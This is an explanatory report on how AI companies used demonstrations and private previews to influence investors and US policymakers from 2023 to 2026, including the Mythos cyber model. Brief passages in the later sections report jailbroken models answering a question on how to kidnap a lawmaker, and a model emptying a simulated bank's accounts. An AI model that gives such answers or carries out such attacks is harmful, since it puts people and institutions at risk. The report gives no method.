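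In the same study, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 0.60% a week from early 2024 to early 2026, and by 0.34% even in weeks without a major release. This fits less well with the idea that launches drive prices. Investors were continually revising their views of these companies, perhaps because they could see customers using the models more. The measure of exposure is also rather rough because it uses only 13 weeks of prices at a time. It ranks the vaccine maker Moderna as the most negatively exposed large company and gives the chip designer AMD negative exposure too.

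### Why look at bonds?

Share prices reflect which companies investors expect to profit from AI more than whether investors expect AI to change the whole economy. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bonds instead, because they pay a fixed amount whichever companies profit. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at today's price, so it falls when the price rises.

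Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 AI release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Their study, as revised in July 2026, found that bond yields fell around releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. In theory, news of powerful AI should instead push yields up, because people who expect to be much richer in future, or who think AI might kill everyone, have less reason to save and so would want fewer bonds.

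To test whether this was chance, they measured how often 5,000 sets of random dates produced an equally large movement. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the probability was about 4% in a window of 15 trading days either side of the release. With 30 days either side, it was 13%, which most economists would consider too high to rule out chance.

They also checked whether forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had changed their estimated date for general AI around each release. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell by a large and statistically significant amount only around the 17 that looked like good news about progress. This is the study's best evidence that investors respond to capability, because publicity alone would probably have lowered yields around the disappointing releases too.

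There are several reasons for doubt. Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. News may have leaked, since outside testers often get models early, or something else may have been moving the bond market. The test also assumes that release dates within a year are as good as random, so it would mislead if companies time releases to suit the markets. Andrews and Farboodi tried to address this by comparing releases with central bank meetings, economic announcements and technology conferences, and the result for long-term bonds held up.

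The size of the effect is harder to accept. In the paper's simplest economic model, the average release cut investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Thirty releases would add up to a cut of 1.5 points, which is very large when consumption usually grows by 2% or 3% a year. Other explanations don't require such pessimism. AI gains might go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and buy bonds, or investors might expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

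*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the result look more fragile. It added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to an earlier version of the list. These include the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose rise preceded a sharp fall in American technology shares in January 2025. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Neither a model's performance nor the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved made a clear difference. If investors were reacting mainly to displays of capability, the better models should have had larger effects.

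Andrews and Farboodi found that share prices moved little around releases, both for the S&P 500 and for Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. This is consistent with the gap that Borri and colleagues found between companies, because a release can lead investors to shift money from expected losers to expected winners without moving the market as a whole.

### The software-share sell-off of early 2026

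At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, including one for legal tasks. An agent carries out a job in many steps, using other programs as it goes. On 3 February, investors sold shares in some of the companies expected to lose out, including those that make software, publish legal information or provide financial data. Bloomberg put the day's losses at about $285 billion, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell by about 16%. Traders named the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service, the business of renting out programs online. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) cites a press report, published within days, on whether the panic was "illogical".

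A second shock came later that month. Anthropic had been promoting its agents as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks and insurers still depend on. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* followed 31 companies through these announcements. Eight earned money from maintaining or replacing old systems, sixteen were financial companies likely to own such systems, and seven were large software and cloud companies used as the benchmark. From 23 to 25 February, the eight service companies had an average abnormal return of −6.4%. The financial companies, which might have been expected to benefit from cheaper modernisation, lost 2.6%.

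The paper rightly presents this as exploratory. It focuses on 24 February partly because that date produced the clearest differences between companies, which makes a striking result more likely. Its figures show that almost all of the fall happened on 23 February, the day CNBC covered the story and IBM, one of the eight, fell by about 13%. Over 24 and 25 February alone, the service companies lost just 0.9%. The benchmark is also awkward because it includes Salesforce and Adobe, software companies that investors also feared AI would hurt.

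Even with these problems, a fall this large is hard to attribute to chance. Investors reacted to Anthropic's description of what its agents could do, before many banks could have used them to replace a large COBOL system. They may have been right to, because a share price is supposed to reflect future profits. The sell-off also hurt companies that had no part in the announcement. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so its valuation could not change until it next raised money.

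### Two companies try to sell their shares

In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it ahead of OpenAI, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Top analyst sees ‘opening of the floodgates for the IPO market’*. It launched a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same week. On 1 June it filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, and OpenAI did the same a week later.

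Anthropic made its IPO filing public on 26 October (Primack, *Anthropic files for its IPO*, 2026). On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the range it had given investors (Ortutay, *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). When trading began the next day, the shares opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, up 17% on the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

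OpenAI has not gone public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush to list (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December, the company had delayed its listing to the first half of 2027. It was still seeking private funding and had lowered its targets because investors were less interested than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

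| 2026 | Company | Amount | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion raised | $852 billion | O'Brien |
| May | Anthropic | $65 billion raised | $965 billion | O'Brien |
| September | OpenAI | $30 billion sought | at least $1.4 trillion | EconoTimes |
| November | Anthropic | $81.3 billion raised in its IPO | $1.5 trillion at the offer price | CBS News, Ortutay |
| 1 December | OpenAI | up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion | EconoTimes |

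News reports differ on Anthropic's value. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower figure than the $1.5 trillion reported at the offer price, even though the shares had risen. The outlets probably counted the shares differently, for example by including or leaving out those promised to employees.

### Capability or revenue?

Anthropic had substantial revenue to show investors, reporting an annualized $47 billion in June. Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI largely to an early focus on business customers. OpenAI had the better-known product and had been giving famous demonstrations since 2017. If investors paid for impressive demonstrations, OpenAI should have had little trouble raising money in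 the autumn.

The comparison is inconclusive, though. OpenAI was asking for a higher price than in March, after Anthropic and SpaceX had together raised more than $150 billion from investors in public offerings. Investors may have admired OpenAI's technology and still thought the shares too expensive.

Revenue alone cannot explain the prices either. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about twenty times its annualized revenue, while the company was losing money. Benedict Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, puts its losses for the year at over $80 billion. Primack wrote that revenue at the large AI companies was not keeping pace with spending. Anyone who paid $83 a share was relying on much larger future profits, and therefore on some view of what later models could do. Tim Law, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told O'Brien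 that the companies' existing products were evidence of a path to profitability and to AGI.

Capability and revenue are also hard to separate, because customers pay for models that work. A business that renews its contract has seen the system succeed and fail on its own tasks, so the renewal is better evidence than a launch event. The business can still be wrong about the long-term value. Axios reported in June that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

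Investors probably rely more on demonstrations when a company is young. DeepMind in 2014 and OpenAI in 2019 had little to sell, so backers had to judge them by their research and demonstrations. By 2026, investors could look at sales, and demonstrations mattered more for how fast they expected those sales to grow. Patrick Corrigan, a law professor at Notre Dame who studies IPOs, told O'Brien that speculation usually has some substance behind it, and that the question is whether the price will match that substance. Anthropic is now a listed company and must publish quarterly results, which will give investors a regular check on its share price.

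## How did AI companies use previews in Washington from 2023 to 2025?

The evidence for how demonstrations in Washington affected officials is what participants said afterwards and the order of events. Officials' opinions aren't measured daily, as stock prices are, so nobody can run an event study on a demonstration. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which gave more of these demonstrations than its rivals, or at least more that reporters heard about.

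OpenAI began showing its models to lawmakers before ChatGPT existed. When it announced the image generator DALL-E in 2021, it sent its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to demonstrate it to them, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January 2023, about two months before GPT-4's release, Altman previewed the model at an off-the-record breakfast with members of Congress. By June he had talked about AI with at least 100 members. Four later cases are better documented.

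| When | Audience | What they saw | What the presenter wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | President Biden | ChatGPT, fake images of himself and his dog, a cloned voice | No known request | An executive order on AI in October |
| 15 May 2023 | About 60 House members | ChatGPT writing a bill and a speech | A federal AI agency, licences and safety standards | A friendly Senate hearing the next day, but no law |
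| Summer 2024 | National security officials | "Strawberry", an unreleased reasoning model | Not public | Release as o1 in September |
| 30 January 2025 | Members of Congress, officials, policy experts and journalists | Deep Research, an unreleased research agent | Infrastructure and a single set of national rules | Release three days later |

### Biden and the picture of his dog

Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, introduced him to ChatGPT in March 2023. She took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed him what the chatbot could do, according to an interview she later gave to Wired. OpenAI had built the chatbot but did not choose the tasks she demonstrated.

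Over the following months, Biden saw fake images of himself and his dog, some bad AI poetry and a demonstration of voice cloning, which needs only three seconds of a person's speech, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told Boak and O'Brien (2023). Reed said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". *Biden signing new AI order* reports that the possibility of false images and sounds led him to prioritise labels and watermarks for anything AI produces. Biden also worried about scammers calling older people and sounding like a relative. His executive order of 30 October told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labelling and watermarking.

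Of the four causal claims, this one has the best support, because it comes from someone who was present and connects a particular experience to a particular provision. However, Reed had a reason to portray the president as closely involved, since he was speaking as the White House launched the order.

The demonstrations explain much less of the order as a whole. Fortune (2023) reported that it was months in the making. Biden's Cabinet and his science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings, and labour and civil rights groups pressed him to deal with harms that were already happening. The order also required leading developers to give the government their safety test results, and a fake picture of a dog doesn't obviously explain that requirement. Reed told a similar story about Biden watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a murderous AI. Both stories explain the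 president's mood better than the contents of a long legal document. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

### A buffet dinner and a friendly hearing

On 15 May 2023, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted a dinner at the Capitol for about 60 House members. Altman answered questions and demonstrated ChatGPT on a big screen for two and a half hours. He asked it to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, then a speech for Johnson to introduce the bill. Lieu told The New York Times that the answers were convincing. Another person in the room described the members as "riveted", according to CNN.

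The task suited members of Congress, who know what a post office bill should look like and could judge the result themselves. A bad draft would also have harmed nobody. They could repeat the test at home, because ChatGPT had been public for almost six months. The dinner was therefore a closed-door demonstration of a public product rather than a private preview, and it was fairer than most demonstrations.

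Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee the next morning. The news site Newsio reported that senators, who had been hostile to most technology executives in recent years, welcomed him, and that one asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the chummy hearing reflected how effective intimate events like his private dinner had been.

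This explanation has a problem, because the dinner was for House members and the hearing was in the Senate. Altman also had dinner with more than a dozen senators, at the invitation of Mark Warner of Virginia, but only on the evening after he testified. West's broader point is easier to defend, because Altman had been meeting privately with lawmakers of both parties since the winter.

The senators gave other reasons for liking Altman. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that other witnesses came with talking points, while Altman was "having a conversation". Altman also asked for regulation, which most committees would welcome. And Blumenthal needed little persuading from OpenAI that AI was powerful. He opened the hearing with a recording of an AI imitating his voice, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023).

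Altman proposed an independent agency for AI, licences for developers and safety standards. That spring, experts and congressional staff told Semafor that legislation to regulate AI could pass both chambers within six months to a year. Despite the goodwill toward Altman, Congress did not create the agency.

People disagree about whether Altman wanted regulation. He had written in 2015, before he had a product to protect, that governments should regulate the most powerful AI tools. But Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, pointed out that licensing and testing could favour established companies such as his. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder," she said. Altman could have wanted regulation and also stood to benefit from it, and his testimony and the dinner are not enough to establish his motives.

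### What did security officials see in 2024?

OpenAI's "Strawberry" demonstration fits the definition of a private preview much better, but the evidence for it is thin. Strawberry was the internal name for a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. In August 2024 The Information, a subscription news site, cited one person with direct knowledge of the meetings as saying that OpenAI had demonstrated the technology to American national security officials that summer. Soto (2024) quoted the passage on the forum LessWrong. The tasks, the officials' reactions and any request OpenAI made are not public.

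McKay, in *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, connects the meetings to OpenAI's promise to give the government early access to new models. On that reading, they were a safety measure that gave officials time to prepare. They could also have been meant to win sales. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that by October OpenAI was pitching its products to the military and the security agencies. OpenAI could easily have had both purposes.

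In late August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, announced an agreement to examine OpenAI's models before release. This early access differed from a demonstration because the institute's staff could choose their own tests and count the failures.

Only the sequence of events suggests that the preview helped lead to OpenAI's later deal with Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and this is weak evidence. OpenAI released the model as o1 on 12 September, as Rachel Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, and its executives went to the White House with other AI leaders the same day, according to The Washington Times (2024). Four months later, OpenAI agreed to install o1 or a related model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. But the two already had a relationship, having announced joint research around the time of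 the Strawberry meetings, and no participant is known to have credited the demonstration with the deal.

### Einstein for energy secretary

OpenAI announced the preview of 30 January 2025 two weeks earlier in a policy document, *AI in America* (2025). In it, the company's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that Altman would hold a gathering in Washington "to preview the state of AI advancement and how it can drive economic growth". In the rest of the document, OpenAI asked for help to build data centres and power supplies, and for export rules that would let it sell to allies. It also proposed a voluntary arrangement in which developers would work with federal agencies to test their models and would be exempt from state rules on the same risks. OpenAI warned that $175 billion of investment would go to Chinese-backed projects if America failed to attract it.

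The company itself connected the demonstration to its policy requests in writing. GZERO Media described the event as part of a national campaign for infrastructure investment that included visits to several states.

Expectations then rose too high. On 19 January Axios (2025) reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents". Meyer (2025) called the story "rather breathless" in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. On 20 January Altman wrote on social media that people should cut their expectations a hundredfold. The next day he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate. Less than a week later, DeepSeek's success raised doubts about whether the United States was as far ahead as OpenAI had claimed.

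The audience on 30 January included Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Doug Burgum, Trump's choice for interior secretary. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, showed them Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report with citations. The Deccan Herald reports that Weil asked it for a briefing on Albert Einstein, as if he were a Senate aide preparing for a hearing on Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. The tool produced a profile and five questions for a senator to ask. Weil said that it could do in five to 30 minutes what might take a person up to 30 days, and argued that it could speed up economic growth.

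Like the post office bill, this was a task the audience knew well. Senators were questioning two of Trump's real nominees that same day. But Einstein was an easy subject, because few people have had more written about them and little of it is in dispute. A real nominee may have a short public record, full of rumours and hostile press coverage. OpenAI acknowledged that the tool could struggle to distinguish authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty. An example about Einstein was unlikely to reveal these faults, which would be serious in a briefing on a real nominee.

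Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) called this the first time OpenAI had previewed technology for US officials before release, but the reports about GPT-4 and Strawberry contradict that. It may have been the first such preview the company advertised.

OpenAI announced the Los Alamos agreement at the same meeting. Up to 15,000 scientists might get access to its models, according to Newsio (2025). OpenAI had already signed the agreement, as it wrote that day in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), so the demonstration cannot have led to it. The agreement was more like part of the presentation, since everyone in the room learned that a nuclear weapons laboratory already trusted the product. OpenAI was still promoting the arrangement at a Washington trade fair in June, according to Goldman's *Big AI isn't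 just lobbying Washington—it's joining it* (2025).

Stargate also came before the preview. Kang and Metz report in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* that, days before the inauguration, Altman spoke with Trump by phone about an announcement. Altman evidently did not need a demonstration to get access to Trump.

The exemption from state rules is a better test, because OpenAI did not have it yet. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that December, but by then many companies had spent a year lobbying for one. No evidence links the order to a demonstration held more than ten months earlier.

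### Too persuasive, or not impressive enough?

Many lawmakers who met Altman thought they had learned something. Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, called him "very direct", and Warner said he had a lot of respect for him. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican at the 2023 hearing, was glad Altman had testified but did not want to be "too laudatory of his company just yet". Axios (2025) gave a public-spirited reason for the 2025 preview, saying that leaders who had seen the next generation of AI were less likely to be caught off guard by it. This preparation is a real benefit that officials have few other ways to get.

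West objected that executives such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, encourage the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to understand. If lawmakers accept this, they rely on the companies to explain the technology, and the companies end up in charge of holding themselves to account.

Congress also had other sources of information about AI. Two MIT professors had given House members what some of them called an "AI 101 course", and Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told Semafor that it was a good description of how complex the technology is. On the morning Altman testified, another Senate committee held an AI hearing whose witnesses included a Stanford law professor and a federal data scientist. It got far less attention than Altman's, although Stanford Law School called it "arguably more important" in a summary. The school is not a neutral judge, since its own professor testified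 there.

Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, attended the January 2025 preview. He wrote on his Substack that it was a two-hour "dog-and-pony show" for "a wholly unimpressive preview of technology" that other laboratories seemed to have demonstrated already. Google had in fact released a similar research tool, also called Deep Research, the month before. Cass thought the engineers might be geniuses but saw no reason to take their advice on labour markets or government reform.

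Cass was hard to impress. In American Compass' *A useful lesson in AI capabilities, and the misunderstandings thereof*, he described an AI-written tariff proposal that imitated technical rigour without any grasp of politics, and wrote that his own experiments with AI always ran into the same shortcoming. Unlike many guests, he could therefore compare the preview with his own experience of AI. But an underwhelming demonstration is weak evidence about where a technology is going, and AI has improved enormously since then, so his judgment was more reliable about the preview itself than about the two years that followed.

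His account also shows that West's concern does not apply to everyone. A preview can fail to impress an informed sceptic but persuade others in the same room. No one surveyed the guests before and after, so the share who were persuaded is unknown.

### How a preview differs from ordinary lobbying

These events were a small part of the lobbying on AI. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cites figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. OpenSecrets counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as in 2022, and 462 in 2024. Much of their work was teaching, with slides and briefing papers. Craig Albright of The Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called this "the primary thing that we do" and said members of Congress wanted to be educated.

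Varun Krovi, who lobbied for an AI safety group, explained that teaching lawmakers works because a lobbyist who offers to answer technical questions is not asking for a vote, so a relationship can form before the lobbyist makes any request. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the campaign had succeeded, citing the lack of AI legislation. This is weak evidence, since Congress fails to pass most bills and lobbyists like to take credit for outcomes their clients wanted.

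Anthropic's visit to Washington in September 2025 was closer to ordinary lobbying. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its head of policy, Jack Clark, pressed for export controls, national transparency rules and a policy on job losses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic presses lawmakers on AI’s economic impact* (2025). The company had just released data on how people in different states use its models, which opponents could read and dispute right away.

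A private preview gives officials knowledge before the public has it, and they may feel some obligation to the company that showed them. Academics cannot offer similar previews. Asu Ozdaglar, who heads electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, told ABC News that academics lack industry's computing resources.

Outsiders also cannot check a preview while it matters. A rival can find an exaggeration in a lobbyist's briefing paper, but only the company knows how the rehearsals for a preview went. Outsiders had to wait three days to test Deep Research, and even then it was available only to people paying $200 a month. They had to wait weeks or months to test Strawberry. This problem did not arise at the House dinner.

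A preview lets a company connect a policy request to something its audience has felt. A senator who hears a familiar voice say words the person never spoke will probably remember it longer than a statistic about fraud. The feeling can be accurate, but it doesn't show which response would work. Altman demonstrated ChatGPT in 2023 while asking for licences and a regulator. By May 2025, a few months after the Deep Research preview, he was telling senators that badly designed rules could slow America down. Tech Policy Press called this a notable shift, and Fortune (2025) found the senators as friendly as before. An impressive system can support either request, since a lawmaker who believes AI is powerful might want to restrain it or to make sure America builds it first.

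Strawberry best fits this description, but it is also the preview with the least evidence of any effect. It may have had none, or the evidence may be missing because officials who attend secret meetings rarely explain their decisions to reporters. In that case, the public record will understate the influence of the most private events. Some later audiences could more easily check what they saw. In April 2026 OpenAI demonstrated a cybersecurity model to about 50 federal cyber defence staff, who could then apply to use it, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

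## Did the demonstrations of 2026 change US policy?

The Trump administration spent its first year removing government controls on AI. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. By August 2026 the administration had a process for examining the most powerful models before release. In the preceding months, Anthropic and OpenAI had privately briefed officials on models that were unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

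| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview; the Treasury secretary meets bank chiefs |
| Early May | The White House considers reviewing new models before release |
| May | Anthropic demonstrates Mythos to a House committee |
| 21 May | President Trump calls off the signing of an executive order on AI security |
| 2 June | Trump signs a weaker version |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
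| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group, at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts its restrictions on Anthropic |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 29–30 July | Altman's planned meetings with officials about OpenAI's next model |
| 4 August | AI companies go over the draft review process in Washington |
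| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce weaknesses in widely used cryptography |

### Fifty organisations get Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It called the programme Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million of free use.

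Anthropic's release showcased a model that most people could not try. Officials learned more about it than the public did, because Anthropic had been discussing with them how it could be used in attack and defence.

Anthropic and the government were in conflict at the time. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Jack Clark said Anthropic did not want a "narrow contracting dispute" to overshadow its concern for national security, according to Saul, who edits the politics newsletter Tangle. Briefing officials may have been responsible, but it was also a good way for Anthropic to regain access to the White House.

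On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to a closed meeting about Mythos (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks*, 2026). A source told Reuters that most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings, so the summons was less dramatic than it sounds. Saul writes that the meeting followed Anthropic's briefing of the administration, which is a more likely cause than that day's headlines.

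Three days later Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. Anthropic had instead said in its announcement that it was holding the model back because it did not yet have good enough safeguards. Both accounts may be true, but Hassett was already describing the release as needing the government's agreement, even though no rule required it.

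Anthropic's standing in Washington improved. On 17 April the Associated Press reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was about to meet Dario Amodei to discuss Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Staff at two or more federal agencies had asked Anthropic about using the model for defence, despite the ban. Axios reported that by early May the White House was writing guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and adopt Anthropic's new models.

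### Trump delays the order, then weakens it

That same week the White House was considering an executive order to give the government a formal role in checking new models. White House officials had described their early plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Commerce Department also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he called off the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he disliked "certain aspects" of it, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing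 AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

He signed a revised version on 2 June. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process that works like this:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
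2. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out any compulsory licence. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said the signed order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that officials would use a supposedly voluntary process to gain control over AI development.

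Anthropic's previews help explain why the order was issued, but they explain much less about its contents, since the review period fell from 90 days to 30 after phone calls from people who wanted less oversight. The order also told agencies to improve their own defences, and some of this happened quickly. On 10 June the federal cybersecurity agency shortened the deadlines for repairing flaws in government software and gave AI-automated attacks as its main reason, according to *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026).

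### Emptying a bank in front of Congress

In May Anthropic gave the House Homeland Security Committee one of the first live demonstrations of Mythos for members of Congress. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, described it in June at an event held by the news site Punchbowl News. The committee's *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026) quotes him. He said Anthropic's staff told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, "and it then went and did it". The model could also find and repair the weakness.

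The bank was presumably a simulation, though neither Garbarino nor the committee said so. What the demonstration proved depends heavily on how well the bank was defended, which is not public either. Any member of Congress could understand the task, as with the post office bill that Altman had ChatGPT write in 2023. But members could try ChatGPT themselves after Altman's demonstration, because it was already public, and they could not try Mythos.

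The demonstration persuaded Garbarino, who said that anyone who watched it would see "that we need to act soon". He wanted federal agencies to have models like Mythos for defence, and he supported testing and guardrails but opposed slowing development down. Anthropic would benefit if agencies bought its models, although his conclusion also follows naturally from what he saw. The White House had begun planning its order before the demonstration or at about the same time, and Garbarino welcomed the order without claiming any part in it. In September he issued a report warning of potential AI-driven attacks (Billy House, *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks*, Newsday, 2026). The demonstration probably gained Anthropic a sympathetic chairman, but nobody has traced a law to it.

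Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) almost certainly misattributes a plan for kidnapping a lawmaker to Anthropic's demonstration. In April, a Department of Homeland Security research centre had shown House members several "jailbroken" models, meaning models without their usual safeguards. Garbarino told Politico afterwards that he had asked one of them how to kidnap a member of Congress. The answer took under three seconds, according to the Politico article reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). By June, the reported time had grown to 30 seconds. Reporters could not attend either session and had to rely on what members remembered.

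### Was Mythos marketing?

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to sell its products and shape the rules. Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering" in October 2025. In April he said people always had to ask whether its warnings were a tactic, but this one was "more on the real side". A model that gets better at writing code, he reasoned, also gets better at finding flaws in it. A month later he helped stop Trump's first order. He evidently believed the capability was real but still opposed the policy that others based on it.

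Saul was more doubtful at first. He pointed out in April that almost everything known about Mythos came from Anthropic, and said that a product too good to release was "a magnum opus of publicity". The technology journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, told him that a company with eager customers would sell a model it thought was safe. But Newton also suggested that Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve everyone, in which case holding the model back would have cost it less than it seemed.

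An unnamed industry figure with access to Project Glasswing gave a more informed criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026). He said that some of Anthropic's public statements were exaggerated and that nobody could simply order Mythos to break into critical systems. He called Mythos "just a model that can do coding tasks better" than the previous generation. His experience gives his view some weight, but several of Anthropic's competitors took part in Glasswing, and readers cannot tell whether he works for one. A security engineer gave Goldman (2026) a milder warning that the stories told by companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can go beyond the facts.

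The best early evidence on the other side came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. It called Mythos a "step up" over earlier models and found that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security. Anthropic reported in its 22 May update on Project Glasswing that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

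Saul had said he would accept that the threat was real if the companies in Glasswing started scrambling to prepare. By late May there were signs of this. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put more than five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release, and Microsoft expected its number of fixes to keep growing. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, so they are probably among the more impressive ones. However, Mozilla and Microsoft had little reason to invent flaws in their own products.

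Anthropic's totals are good evidence that Mythos could find flaws in bulk, but much weaker evidence that anyone's software had become safer. Mythos scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number, including that maintainers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw and that many were overloaded.

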